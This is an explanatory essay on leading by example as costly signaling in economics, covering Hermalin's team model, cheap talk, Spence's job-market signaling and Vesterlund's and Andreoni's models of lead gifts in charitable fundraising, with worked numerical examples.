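# Leading by example as a signal of what the leader knows

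## What a leader's contribution can tell people who know less

In economics, leading by example means contributing to a shared project first, where others can see it before they decide whether to contribute. Suppose a team is preparing a bid for a large contract. One member used to work for the client and knows whether the bid has a real chance, but her colleagues do not. On Friday evening, as they are leaving, she starts drafting the bid. If they reason that she probably wouldn't give up her evening for a hopeless bid, they can infer that it probably has a real chance, and some of them may stay to help.

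Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, built a theory on situations of this kind. He distinguishes leadership from authority, which people have to obey, and asks why they would choose to follow a leader who often has reasons to mislead them. The same puzzle arises outside the workplace. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, mention the donor who gives to a charity before other donors do and the country that commits to an environmental agreement before the rest.

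### Public goods and free riding

The bid is what economists call a public good, something that benefits everyone in a group regardless of who contributed to it. If the team wins, the colleague who went home at five shares in the bonus.

Potters and colleagues use a game for two players in which the difficulty is easy to see. Each player has one unit of effort and either keeps it or contributes it. A kept unit is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to anybody else. A contributed unit pays an amount *m* to each of the two players, including the one who contributed it. So each player ends up with

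payoff = 1 − own contribution + *m* × (both players' contributions added together).

The number *m* is the value of the project, that is, how much each unit of contribution returns. (In Hermalin's theory the corresponding letter is θ.)

Suppose *m* is 0.75 and both players know it. If both contribute, each ends up with 1.5. If neither does, each ends up with 1. Both prefer the first outcome, but they will not reach it if each cares only about his own payoff. If his partner contributes, a player gets 1.75 by keeping his unit and 1.5 by contributing it. If his partner keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0.75 by contributing it. He is better off by 0.25 in either case if he keeps his unit, and the same is true for her, so both keep their units and end up with 1 each. This is called free riding, which means contributing less than is best for the group because the others share the benefit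 of a contribution while the contributor alone bears its cost.

In a group of *N* people, the trouble arises when *m* lies between 1/*N* and 1. For ten people, that range begins at 0.1. Below 1/*N*, the project is not worth anybody's effort. Above 1, each person gets back more than he puts in, so he contributes without prompting. Hermalin's teams have the same problem, as does any profit-sharing scheme. As Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) explain in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, each member receives only a fraction of what his effort earns, so he works less than would be best for the team.

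### Why saying so is not enough

Now suppose that only one of the two players, the informed leader, knows *m*. This is private information that the other player, the follower, cannot observe. Let *m* be either 0.25 or 1.5, with equal chances. At 0.25, the project wastes effort because a unit worth 1 yields only 0.5 for the two players together. At 1.5, both should contribute. The follower knows only the odds. The average *m* is 0.875, which is below 1, so he keeps his unit. This is a mistake in the half of cases where *m* is 1.5, but only the leader can tell which cases those are.

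The follower learns nothing if the leader simply tells him the project is worthwhile, because he knows she would say so whether its value was 0.25 or 1.5. If the value is 0.25 and she persuades him that it is 1.5, he contributes and she keeps her own unit, which leaves her with 1.25 instead of 1 and him with 0.25. If the value really is 1.5, she also wants him to contribute, because she gains 1.5 when he does. Wallis and colleagues describe the same problem in Hermalin's team, where the leader has an incentive to announce the highest possible value and the workers, knowing this, disregard the announcement.

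Economists call such a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. It can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a firm that must place a new employee in either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the firm can ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, asking her is useless. If she wants to exaggerate her ability only slightly, she can still convey something about it, but only in rough terms.

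Whether talk is informative therefore depends on whether the speaker's wishes vary with the truth. The leader's wishes in the example don't vary, since she wants the follower's effort at both 0.25 and 1.5. In *Lecture 4* of his game theory course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives this as a standard case in which talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium, because the speaker always wants the listener to choose the same one of two actions.

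The leader may have evidence, such as an email from the client, and then she is not confined to cheap talk, because she could not produce the email if the client had never written it. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. One of Hermalin's illustrations is Martin Luther King marching at the head of civil rights marches, and Wallis and colleagues reply that King's speeches surely mattered to his followers too. That seems right, but the effect they have in mind works through hope and other emotions, and a follower can become more hopeful without learning anything about whether the project will be worthwhile.

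### How a costly act can separate good news from bad

Suppose the leader decides first what to do with her unit, and the follower sees her choice. The table gives the leader's payoff in three situations. It also includes a third possible value of the project, 0.6, which is used below.

| Value of the project (*m*) | Both keep their units | She keeps hers and talks him into contributing | She contributes and he copies her |
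|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

At 0.25 the leader would gladly talk the follower into contributing, but she would not contribute to persuade him, because she would have only 0.5 even if he copied her and she can have 1 by doing nothing. At 1.5 she is glad to contribute. If these are the only possible values, a follower who sees her contribute can conclude that the value is 1.5 and that he should contribute too. Her contribution is a signal, meaning a costly, visible act from which others can infer what she knows. Economists call this outcome, in which leaders with different knowledge act differently, a separating equilibrium.

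The inference fails if the lower value is 0.6 instead of 0.25. A leader who knows that the value is 0.6 can now gain by contributing, because she ends up with 1.2 if the follower copies her. She therefore contributes whether the value is 0.6 or 1.5. This is called pooling. Leaders with different knowledge act alike, so the follower learns nothing from the contribution. He has to rely on the average of the two values, 1.05, which is just high enough to make him contribute. An onlooker would see a leader contribute and a follower copy her, exactly as in the separating case, but if the value is 0.6, the follower would have kept his unit had he known. There are also mixed cases. Kreps and Sobel (1994) point out in *Signalling* that with more than two possible kinds of private knowledge, some may show in what people do while others stay hidden.

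For separation, contributing must affect a leader with good news differently from one with bad news. This requirement is usually stated as the single-crossing condition, under which a given contribution is more worthwhile to a leader who knows the value is high than to one who knows it is low. (The name comes from a graph in which each curve joins the combinations of signal and reward that one kind of sender finds equally good. The curves for any two kinds cross only once.) The game above meets the condition because the leader's own return from contributing depends on the value. Contributing one unit costs her 1 and returns *m*, so before the follower does anything, she loses 0.75 if *m* is 0.25 and gains 0.5 if *m* is 1.5.

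The standard example is the labour market in Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2, but any given amount of education costs the less productive workers twice as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, and that this amount costs a less productive worker between 1 and 2. It then costs a more productive worker between 1/2 and 1, so the extra pay of 1 covers the cost only for the more productive workers. They get the education and the others don't, so the employer's guess about who is more productive is right, even though the education has made nobody more productive.

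Spence shows that education could never be an informative signal if it cost both groups the same. Everyone might still acquire it, because the employer would think badly of anyone without it. He also shows that a difference in costs is necessary but not sufficient. If workers could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not set the more productive workers apart, and three would cost them more than they would gain from the higher wage.

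The same problem arises with the leader whose project is worth 0.6. The single-crossing condition holds for her too, but she can give only one unit or none, and one unit is too little to deter a leader with bad news. If leaders can give two units while the follower still has only one, a leader at 0.6 would not give two, because they would cost her 2 and return 1.2, a loss of 0.8, and the follower's unit would bring her only 0.6. A leader at 1.5 would still give both. Hermalin's theory gives the amount that is enough when the leader can choose any contribution.

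In Spence's example, education doesn't make workers more productive, whereas the leader's drafting on Friday evening gets part of the bid written. A contribution can therefore help the group even if nobody infers anything from it.

All of this reasoning uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each person acts in the way that is best given what they believe, and these beliefs fit what the others actually do. In the separating case, the follower believes that only a leader with good news contributes, and acts on that belief. Given how the follower acts, only a leader with good news wants to contribute, so the belief is correct.

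A leader's behavior and her followers' beliefs can also sustain each other in odd ways. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, notes that signaling games often have many equilibria because the rule for updating beliefs does not settle what to think after an act that nobody takes in equilibrium. The original game, with one unit each and values of 0.6 and 1.5, has a second equilibrium in which the leader never contributes. The follower contributes because the average value makes it worthwhile, but he would treat a contribution from her as a sign of the low value and keep his unit. That belief is perverse, because a leader with the low value could only lose by contributing. Game theorists have rules for discarding equilibria that rest on beliefs like this. Still, the example shows that the cost of an act does not determine its meaning by itself, because followers also interpret the act by what they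 expect leaders with good and bad news to do.

### Other reasons for copying a leader

Visible first contributions seem to raise later ones. Potters and colleagues cite field studies in which a national telethon raised more when donors' names and pledges were public, and churches collected more with open baskets than with closed ones. The donors may have learned something about the cause from seeing others give, but these results don't establish that, because people also follow a leader for other reasons.

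A follower may also contribute out of reciprocity, because he sees the leader's contribution as a kindness and wants to return it, whatever he thinks of the project. A leader who expects this has a selfish reason to contribute, and the result can look just like successful signaling.

Another is a wish for equal shares. Suppose the leader has contributed in the first game, where both players know that *m* is 0.75. If the follower copies her, each has 1.5. If he keeps his unit, he has 1.75 and she has 0.75, so he is ahead by 1. Potters and colleagues calculate that he will copy her if each unit of being ahead bothers him as much as losing 0.25 would. This is a fairly mild dislike of being ahead. If the leader foresees that he will copy her, she will contribute even if she does not care about equality, because she gets 1.5 instead of 1.

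Status and prestige can have similar effects. A donor may give because an admired person gave first, or because the neighbours can see the donation.

Signaling requires that the follower not know the project's value, while these other motives can operate even when the follower does. If everyone already knows what the project is worth, a leader's contribution can't inform anyone about it, but it can still be kind, cause embarrassment or bring prestige. Potters and colleagues designed a laboratory experiment around this difference. The difference also matters in practice, because a follower who copies out of gratitude or embarrassment may follow a leader into a poor project as readily as into a good one.

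### Questions to ask of a leader's contribution

Somebody who has to decide whether a particular contribution really conveyed information can take the matter in this order:

1. How large would the contribution have to be before a leader with bad news would decline to make it?
2. Would followers who were convinced add to what the leader gave, or would they decide that enough had been done and cut their own contributions?
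3. Could followers see what the contribution cost the leader, and did she have some other motive that would explain it equally well?
4. Do people copy leaders less when they already know the project's value, as they should if they copy for the sake of information?
5. Where experiments disagree about that, how much of the copying is reciprocity?
6. What do the answers imply for a company developing AI that makes a costly investment in safety and hopes its rivals will conclude that it privately knows of a serious risk?

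## Working out how large a contribution must be to be believed

A leader who can give only one unit or none may be unable to give enough to be believed. In Hermalin's model, the leader can choose any amount of effort, so her followers can work out how much is enough.

### The team and its contract

*N* workers share a project. Together they produce

*V* = θ × (all their efforts added together),

where θ is the value of the project. They divide *V* among themselves, and each bears the cost of his own effort. Zhou (2012), in *Essays on Microeconomics*, explains Hermalin's result with three workers who have equal shares and for whom an effort of *x* costs *x*²/2, so that each further bit of effort is harder than the last. Each worker then ends up with

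payoff = (θ/3) × (total effort) − *x*²/2.

The contract can depend on total output and even, as Wallis and colleagues note, on what somebody announces about θ beforehand, but not on θ itself or on how hard each person worked. No money comes in from outside, so the workers' shares have to add up to 100 percent. The workers therefore cannot all receive the full return on their effort, and they free ride.

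At effort *x*, a little more effort costs a worker *x* per unit and brings him θ/3 per unit. He therefore chooses *x* = θ/3, although the team would do best if he chose θ. Because output is a simple sum, this is his best choice whatever the others do.

After everyone has signed the contract, one worker, the leader, learns θ. She works first, and the other two can see her work. They know only how likely each value of θ is.

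### Two possible values

As an illustration, let θ be either 1 or 2 in Zhou's three-worker setting. If everyone knew its value, each worker would give 1/3 when θ is 1 and 2/3 when θ is 2. So two followers who believe that θ is 2 give 2/3 of a unit more in total than two who believe that it is 1.

The leader receives a third of what this extra effort produces, which is worth 4/18 to her if θ is really 1 and 8/18 if it is 2. (Eighteenths make the later comparisons easier.) If the followers believed whatever she said, she would say "2" in both cases, so they ignore what she says.

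Now suppose the followers go by the leader's effort. If θ is 1, the effort that suits her best, leaving the followers aside, is 1/3. If she raises her effort to *x*, her share of the extra output doesn't make up for the extra effort, and her net loss is (*x* − 1/3)²/2. She will accept this loss as long as it is smaller than the 4/18 she would gain by being mistaken for a leader with good news. The two are equal when (*x* − 1/3)² = 4/9, which happens at *x* = 1, so a low-value leader is willing to work harder to pass as a high-value one only up to that point.

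So a high-value leader cannot convince anyone by giving 2/3, the effort she would choose if θ were public. She has to give 1.

| | Leader who knows θ = 1 | Leader who knows θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort she would give if θ were public | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gain if followers believe 2 instead of 1 | 4/18 | 8/18 |
| Net loss from giving 2/3 | 1/18 | 0 |
| Net loss from giving 1 | 4/18 | 1/18 |

It remains to check that she wants to. Giving 1 instead of 2/3 costs her 1/18, and being believed brings her 8/18. She ends up with 19/18, against 12/18 if she gave 2/3 and the followers took her for a low-value leader. (At exactly 1 the low-value leader is indifferent, so one has to assume that she does not bluff when she gains nothing by it, or else add a hair to the 1.)

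The difference between 1 and 2/3 is the signaling premium, which is how much more a leader contributes than she would if everyone knew the value. A leader who knows that θ is 1 gives 1/3, the same as she would if θ were public, because she gains nothing by working harder to show that the news is bad. Hermalin (2014), in *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, describes this as a standard result in signaling models.

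The table shows the single-crossing condition. The high-value leader gains more from being believed and loses less by making the same effort, because θ multiplies everything the leader receives but does not affect the cost of effort, *x*²/2. At effort *x*, one more unit of work leaves her no worse off if it brings 3*x*/θ − 1 units of work from the followers. At *x* = 1, that is two units when θ is 1 and half a unit when θ is 2.

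If the firm paid the leader a fixed bonus for each unit of her followers' effort instead of a share of output, her pay would not depend directly on θ. Her followers could then learn nothing about θ from her effort, just as employers learn nothing from education in Spence's example when it costs both groups the same.

A contribution can be believable without including a premium, so an observer who looks only for visible excess would miss some signals. According to Wallis and colleagues, workers in Hermalin's two-value case believe the good news only if the leader gives more than she would with public information. In the example, this is true only while the high value is less than five times the low one. If the two possible values are 1 and 6, a high-value leader would give 2 even with public information. A low-value leader who copied her would lose 25/18 and gain only 20/18, so an effort of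 2 is convincing with nothing added. With *N* workers, the premium disappears once the high value is 2*N* − 1 times the low one.

### Why 1 and not some other amount

Other outcomes are possible in the same example. If the followers believed the value was high only when the leader gave at least 1.3, the high-value leader would give 1.3. She would give up to about 1.61 rather than be taken for a low-value leader. Now suppose instead that the two values are equally likely and both kinds of leader give 2/3. The followers then act on the average value of 1.5 and give 1/2 each. If they would treat any other contribution from the leader as a sign of low value, neither kind of leader wants to change what she gives.

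Game theorists call the separating outcome with the smallest efforts, here 1, the least-cost separating equilibrium. The best-known argument for expecting it is the intuitive criterion, under which followers who see an unexpected act should rule out any leader who could not gain by it even if they read it as favorably as possible. Followers then have no reason to require 1.3, because a low-value leader would already lose by giving 1.1. Wolitzky shows in *Lecture 3* that in Spence's education example, with two types of worker, the criterion leaves only the least-cost outcome. With three or more types, the same result requires a stricter rule.

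The criterion also removes the outcome in which both leaders give 2/3. The low-value leader earns 6/18 in that outcome, and would earn slightly less by giving 0.92, even if the followers took her for a high-value leader. The followers should therefore conclude that anyone who gives 0.92 is a high-value leader, and a high-value leader will then give 0.92 instead of 2/3.

Kreps and Sobel report the objection that this kind of reasoning compares every departure with payoffs in an outcome that the argument itself calls into question. The example supports the objection. Once high-value leaders switch to an effort of 0.92, followers will take anyone who still gives 2/3 for a low-value leader. Such a leader can then count on a payoff of only 5/18, so she too would rather give 0.92, and that effort no longer distinguishes anybody. An effort of 1 avoids this problem, because a low-value leader gains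 nothing by it even when the alternative is to be recognized as low-value. It seems right to judge a real contribution the same way, by whether a low-value leader would gain from making it if everybody would otherwise recognize her as one.

### Any value from zero upwards

When θ has two possible values, the high-value leader has to deter imitation by only one other type. Hermalin's model also covers the case where θ can be any positive number. In that case, one can find the leader's effort by guessing its form and checking the guess.

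Suppose that she always gives *k*θ, for some number *k* still to be found. Followers who see an effort of *x* infer that θ is *x*/*k*, and each of them gives 1/*N* of that. Each further unit of effort from her therefore brings (*N* − 1)/(*kN*) units from the others, and she chooses *x* to make

(θ/*N*) × [*x* + (*N* − 1)*x*/(*kN*)] − *x*²/2

as large as possible. She stops where the return on a little more effort equals its cost, that is, at

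*x* = (θ/*N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)/(*kN*)].

The 1 in the bracket stands for her own work and the other term for the work she draws from her followers. If the followers' inference is to be correct, this *x* has to equal *k*θ. Putting *k*θ in its place and cancelling θ gives

*k*² − *k*/*N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*² = 0,

and the positive solution is

*k* = (1 + √(4*N* − 3)) / (2*N*).

Zhou's formula for teams with any division of shares reduces to this when the shares are equal. For three workers, *k* is 2/3. The leader gives 2θ/3, twice what she would give if θ were public, and each follower gives θ/3.

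A leader who knows that θ is 2 thus gives 4/3 here, whereas a contribution of 1 was enough when the only other possible value of θ was 1. She must give more because followers now have to distinguish her from leaders at 1.9 and 1.99 as well, who gain nearly as much from being believed and can copy her nearly as easily. If the possible values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a similar calculation gives a contribution of about 1.15 when θ is 2. How much a leader must give therefore depends on what else her followers think she might know, and a contribution that convinces people choosing between "hopeless" and "excellent" may not convince people who suspect "fairly good".

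The formula also shows what happens in larger teams. Apart from the efforts for three workers, the figures in the table are worked illustrations.

| Workers | Effort of each if θ is public | Leader's effort when she signals | Her payoff, compared with public θ | Part of the welfare lost to free riding that is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | θ/3 | 2θ/3 | 80% | 25% |
| 7 | θ/7 | 3θ/7 | 69% | 8% |
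| 21 | θ/21 | 5θ/21 | 61% | 2% |

In a team of 21, the leader works five times as hard as she would with public information, because a leader with twenty followers would gain a lot by misleading them about θ. Her followers learn θ exactly, as they do in a team of three. But they do most of the free riding, and they still free ride when they know θ, so a fully informative example can do very little to reduce it.

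### Who pays for the signal

For three workers, total welfare (the sum of all payoffs) is θ² when the leader signals, against 5/6 θ² when θ is public and 3/2 θ² if everyone gave what is best for the team. The team therefore does better when two of its members start out not knowing θ. Zhou's explanation is that everyone works too little to begin with, and the need to convince the others makes the leader work more.

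In the two-value example, we can separate this benefit from the benefit of the information itself. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If nobody knows θ, average welfare is 1.88. If everybody knows it, the average rises to 2.08, because people work harder when the project is worth more. If only the leader knows it and she signals, the average is 2.28. About half of the increase from 1.88 to 2.28 comes from followers knowing what the project is worth, and the rest comes from the signaling premium.

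The leader does not share in that second half. When θ is public, each of the three workers earns 5/18 θ². When the leader signals, each follower earns 7/18 θ² and she earns 4/18 θ². Her followers receive two thirds of what her extra effort produces, while she bears its whole cost. Zhou asks who would want to lead on these terms, and answers that a fixed payment, agreed in advance, could make up her loss without changing how hard anyone works. The followers could afford this payment because they gain 4/18 θ² between them and she loses only 1/18 θ².

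Even without such a payment, the leader may have little choice but to go first. In the two-value example with equal odds, suppose she could instead work unseen, at the same time as the followers, who would then base their effort on the average value. A high-value leader would earn 16/18, less than the 19/18 she gets by going first. She therefore goes first, so followers can infer that a leader who doesn't has bad news. Hermalin's 2014 draft describes this as a general feature of such models, in which a leader may want to hide bad news but her attempt to do so makes followers so pessimistic that she ends up revealing it.

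She would do better still if she had proof of θ, like the client's email in the bid example. The same draft calls this hard information. If she showed it, everyone would give θ/3 and she would earn 5/18 θ² instead of 4/18 θ², so she would be willing to pay an auditor up to 1/18 θ² for a certificate the others trusted. A reputation for honesty would work equally well, and Hermalin reports that leaders' desire for one is a central finding of this literature. Each follower, however, loses 2/18 θ² if she can prove θ, because she then stops doing the extra work.

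An outsider can check the theory's prediction that a leader will not make a large sacrifice to convey a fact she could easily have documented. If she does make one, she may be unable to disclose the evidence, the others may not trust it, or she may not be trying to convey information at all.

### Giving up money instead of working

Hermalin's other device is leading by sacrifice, in which the leader signals by giving up money or paying her followers instead of contributing more to the project. Wallis and colleagues quote his examples of a leader who promises a big party or more vacation at the end of a project, or who buys pizza and coffee for people working evenings. In the experiment in *Leadership in Teams*, the leader gives up part of her own payoff.

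A dollar costs every leader the same, but leaders with a higher θ gain more from being believed because each unit of followers' effort is worth θ/3 to them. This difference is enough to separate leaders with good news from bluffers. In the two-value example, a bluffer would gain 4/18 from being believed and a leader with good news would gain 8/18, so a payment of 4/18 is convincing and still leaves the high-value leader better off. But the payment is four times the 1/18 she loses when she signals by example. She loses less that way because extra effort brings her some return when the project is good, while money she hands over brings none.

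When θ can take any value, a leader whose followers take the value to be *t* gains 2θ*t*/9 from their work. For honesty to be her best policy at every θ, the payment that signals θ has to be θ²/9, which is half of the 2θ²/9 she gains when they believe the true value. This agrees with a general result in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) on the fraction of the benefit of being believed that a sender uses up in obtaining it. For payoffs of this form, the fraction is exactly one half, and for a broad class of costs it stays the same when the stakes rise. If being believed were worth ten times as much to the leader, the payment would therefore have to be ten times as large, so a few pizzas can hardly convince her followers when she stands to collect a large bonus.

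The payoffs for three workers, in units of θ²/18, compare as follows. The two rows on sacrifice are worked illustrations.

| | Leader | Each follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is public, or the leader can prove it | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Leading by example | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Leading by sacrifice, money goes to the followers | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Leading by sacrifice, money is wasted | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Everyone gives what is best for the team | 9 | 9 | 27 |

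A payment to the followers is a transfer, so Wallis and colleagues say it has no direct effect on welfare. Total welfare is what it would be if θ were public. Followers learn as much from the payment as from an example, but nobody does any additional work. If the leader burns the money or spends it on something useless, the team is worse off than with public information, though it may still be better off than if the followers were uninformed.

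### What the calculation takes for granted

Output is additive, so an hour of the leader's work neither replaces nor improves an hour of anyone else's. Zhou assumes this partly to isolate the effect of information. Under this assumption, the order of moves makes no difference if everybody knows θ, so any change when the leader goes first must come from what the others learn from her. If her work instead used up the tasks worth doing, followers could believe her completely and still give less, which is called crowding out.

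Each person's share of the output is fixed and known. A leader with a larger share has more to gain from persuading people, so she has to work harder to be believed. By Zhou's formula, an effort of 0.6 means that θ is 0.9 if the leader receives a third of the output, but only about 0.74 if she receives half and the others a quarter each. Followers who are wrong about her share will misread her effort even if they otherwise reason correctly. In a worked calculation for three people, total welfare is highest when the leader receives a little over a fifth of the output, since the wish to persuade already motivates her, but the gain over equal shares is only about 2 percent.

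In the model, the leader knows θ exactly. Zhou shows that if the leader has only an estimate, the same formulas hold with the estimate in place of θ, provided that the workers don't mind risk. Her followers then learn her estimate, including any error in it. They also can't count on her having researched the project carefully, because research costs her something and she receives only 4/18 of the welfare that a good project generates. Zhou finds that when nobody can check how much research a leader has done, the leader generally does less than would be best for the team.

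Finally, the followers see exactly how much effort the leader has made, and she cannot take it back. The amounts change in Zhou's variation on the model, where workers form a chain and each sees only the person just before him. They would also change if she could take effort back. In the two-value example, the low-value leader declines to give 1 because she would lose 4/18 by doing so. If she could recover part of that loss by slacking after the others had committed themselves, an effort of 1 would no longer deter her, and the followers would have to ask for more.

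## Checking whether followers will add to the leader's contribution or cut their own

In Hermalin's team, one person's work never makes another's less useful, so a follower who learns that the project is good always works harder. A gift to a charity, however, can reduce the need for further gifts. If a museum needs a new roof and the first donor pays for most of it, her gift may convince the second donor that the museum deserves support, but he may still decide that it no longer needs much from him. This crowding out makes him want to give less, even though what he learned from her gift makes him want to give more.

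### When everybody knows the value

Crowding out is easiest to see when followers have nothing to learn from the leader. In 1994 Varian showed that donors who all know the value of a public good can give less in total if one gives first than if they all give at once. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested a two-player version of his model, and their numbers illustrate the effect.

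Each player has 17 tokens and earns 50 points for every token kept. Tokens in a shared account earn points for both players, but each further token earns less than the one before. The player who gains more from the shared account would put in 15 tokens if she were the only contributor, while the other would put in 6. Neither wants to add anything once the total reaches the amount he or she would contribute alone.

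When they choose at the same time, she gives 15 and he gives nothing. Suppose instead that she goes first and can't change her choice afterwards. If she gives nothing, he has to provide for himself, so he gives 6. She then earns 1,340 points, compared with 1,150 when she gives 15, so she gives nothing. The total falls from 15 tokens to 6, and his earnings fall from 1,555 points to 890.

In the experiment, pairs of students gave 14.3 tokens on average when they chose at the same time and 10.2 when the keener player went first. This drop was smaller than the theory predicts, and in only 7 percent of the games in which the keener player went first did that player give exactly 0 and the other give 6. Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) later found that players with some control over the order of moves avoided the harmful order and tended to delay their contributions.

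Varian's result also requires that the first donor can commit to giving only once. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, doubts that donors can, since a charity is unlikely to refuse a second gift. If the keener player can add tokens while the other is choosing, her opening zero no longer commits her, and the total returns to 15. So when everyone knows what a charity is worth, announcing the first gift either lowers the total or makes no difference. Fundraisers announce first gifts anyway, and Vesterlund's explanation is that donors often don't know what the charity is worth.

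### Paying to find out whether a charity is any good

Her model has two donors and a charity that is either good or worthless, with equal chances. Let each donor have an income of 100. A donor's satisfaction is

√(money kept) + θ × √(total given by both),

where θ is 1 if the charity is good and 0 if it is worthless. Events run as follows:

1. The charity, which knows its own quality, decides whether it will announce the first gift.
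2. The first donor decides whether to pay to learn the quality. The second donor can't see whether she has done so.
3. The first donor gives.
4. If the charity announces her gift, the second donor sees the amount before he gives. She can add a further gift at the same time, without seeing his.

If both donors knew that the charity was good, each would give 33. A donor who knows the charity is good gives (100 − *g*)/2 when the other gives *g*, so he cuts his own gift by 50 cents for every extra dollar she gives. If neither knew the quality, each would give 11, and the charity would collect 22 whether it was good or worthless.

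Suppose the first donor has checked and found that the charity is good. She wants the second donor to know, because he will then give more. A donor who had found the charity worthless would not imitate her, since she would gain nothing from his gift. A donor who never checked is more likely to imitate her, because she still thinks the charity may be good, wants him to give generously, and has saved the cost of checking. If a gift of 33 were enough to convince him that the charity is good, she would gladly give 33.

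The informed donor therefore has to give so much that an uninformed one would rather admit her ignorance, give 11 and see him give 11 too. The uninformed donor is indifferent when

√(100 − *g*) + ½ √((100 + *g*)/2) = √89 + ½ √22,

with the ½ standing for her doubt about the charity. The solution is about 43. The second donor then gives 28.5.

The outcomes compare as follows when checking costs next to nothing.

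| | First donor gives | Second donor gives | Good charity collects | Worthless charity collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the quality | 11 | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| First donor checks, gift stays hidden | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Everybody knows the quality | 33 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| First donor checks, charity announces the gift | 43 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 0 |

(The first donor's figures in the second and fourth rows are for a good charity. She gives a worthless one nothing.)

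Whether the second donor adds to the first donor's gift or cuts his own depends on the comparison. He gives 28.5, far more than the 11 he would give if neither donor knew the charity's quality, but less than the 33 he would give if the quality were public. Her gift includes a signaling premium of about 10, which leads him to give about 5 less than in the public case. Because he offsets only about half of the premium, a good charity collects more than it would if everyone knew its quality from the start.

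In the second row, the follower knows that the leader has checked the charity but can't see what she found. He gives nothing because he expects her to give generously if the charity deserves it, and his gift would be wasted if it doesn't. Vesterlund finds that this outcome can also be an equilibrium when checking costs very little, although a good charity would do better in the equilibrium with announcements.

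Her right to give again hardly matters once she has given 43, since she doesn't want to give more. But it also gives her another way to deceive him. She could give 11 at first, let him believe that she hasn't checked, and make up the difference later. He would then give only 11, and she would give 44 in all, so the charity would collect about 56. If she instead signals honestly by giving 43 at the start, she gives slightly less and the charity collects 71.5.

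### What happens when checking is expensive

Vesterlund calculates that the first donor will pay up to 19 to learn the charity's quality if the charity will announce her gift. If the gift stays hidden and the donors still think the charity is equally likely to be good or bad, she will pay only about 5. The information is worth more to her when she can use it to influence someone else's giving. If checking costs 10, she will do it only when others will see her gift, so an announcement can lead a donor to gather information as well as pass it on.

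When checking costs more than 19, nobody checks. An announced gift then reveals nothing about the charity's quality, and good and worthless charities each collect 22. If the second donor knows that checking is too expensive for the first, he has no reason to take her gift as a sign that the charity is good. Someone judging a real first gift can likewise ask how much it would have cost the donor to find out whether the project was any good, and whether she had enough at stake to bother.

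The follower won't check for himself after the leader's announcement, even if checking is as easy for him as for her. If he did, she would have every reason to check secretly and pretend to know nothing, leaving him to discover the good news. He would then conclude that she had checked. So only the leader ends up knowing, although both started out equally ignorant.

### Why a convincing gift can still lower the total

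In Hermalin's model, the leader's example raises the total. Vesterlund points out that this result may not hold for charitable gifts, because his team has no crowding out. She says that if the first donor can commit to giving only once, the charity will often prefer not to announce the gift.

A variation on her numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first donor always knows the quality, as Hermalin's leader does, and can give only once. A token gift is now convincing, since a donor who knew the charity was worthless would gain nothing by giving even a dollar. So she gives a dollar, and the second donor correctly concludes that the charity is good and gives about 50. The total is about 50, but two donors who both knew the quality and gave at the same time would have given 67 between them. If the donors had thought at the outset that the charity was 80 percent likely to be good, hiding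 her gift would have brought in 56.

In this example, the charity loses by announcing her gift even though the gift is perfectly informative. The second donor learns from it both that the charity is good and that she has left him to pay the rest. A leader's contribution is less likely to have this effect if she can be expected to give again, or if she had to give a lot to be believed.

### Why the lead gift has to be large

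The first gift to a fundraising campaign is typically the largest. A manual quoted in Andreoni's (2006) *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* advises fundraisers to get at least 10 percent of the whole sum from the first donor. Andreoni's explanation starts with the possibility that a charity is mediocre, rather than excellent or worthless. A donor who has checked the quality of a mediocre charity would still like others to think it excellent, because she benefits from whatever they give. An ordinary gift therefore can't convince them that the charity is excellent.

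Suppose there are eleven donors, each with an income of 100 and the preferences in Vesterlund's model, and that θ is 1 for an excellent charity and ½ for a mediocre one. If everybody knew that the charity was excellent, each would give about 8. If only the leader knows, she has to give about 44 before a leader who knew the charity was mediocre would not copy her. With two donors the figure is almost the same, 43, but each would give 33 if both knew the charity was excellent. The lead gift stands out more in a large group because each member would normally give little.

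The ten followers respond to the gift of 44 by giving 5 each instead of 8. The leader gives about 36 more than she would if the quality were public, but the charity is only about 3 better off. Andreoni also finds in his own model that, with many donors, the total is almost what it would be if everyone knew the quality. So a lead gift in a large campaign may be very valuable as information about quality, but the extra amount the leader gives mostly saves the followers money.

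### Why the richest person ends up giving it

The leader pays for the checking and the premium while everyone else gets the benefit, so each potential donor would rather somebody else went first. Andreoni treats this as a waiting game. In his model, donors want to pay for a building that everyone can use until some final date, but nobody will give until someone has established that it is worth having. The longer they wait, the less time they have to use it.

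As time passes, people drop out because the remaining years of use no longer justify a gift from them. The richest person drops out last, since a dollar matters least to her. Eventually only she would still give, and if checking is cheap relative to her income, she will then check and lead. The others foresee this, so none of them leads shortly before that moment. She foresees that they will wait, and if she will have to pay eventually, she does better to pay while there is more time left to use the building. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment, back to the beginning. She therefore leads immediately, and if she gives nothing, the others infer that she has checked the project and found it poor.

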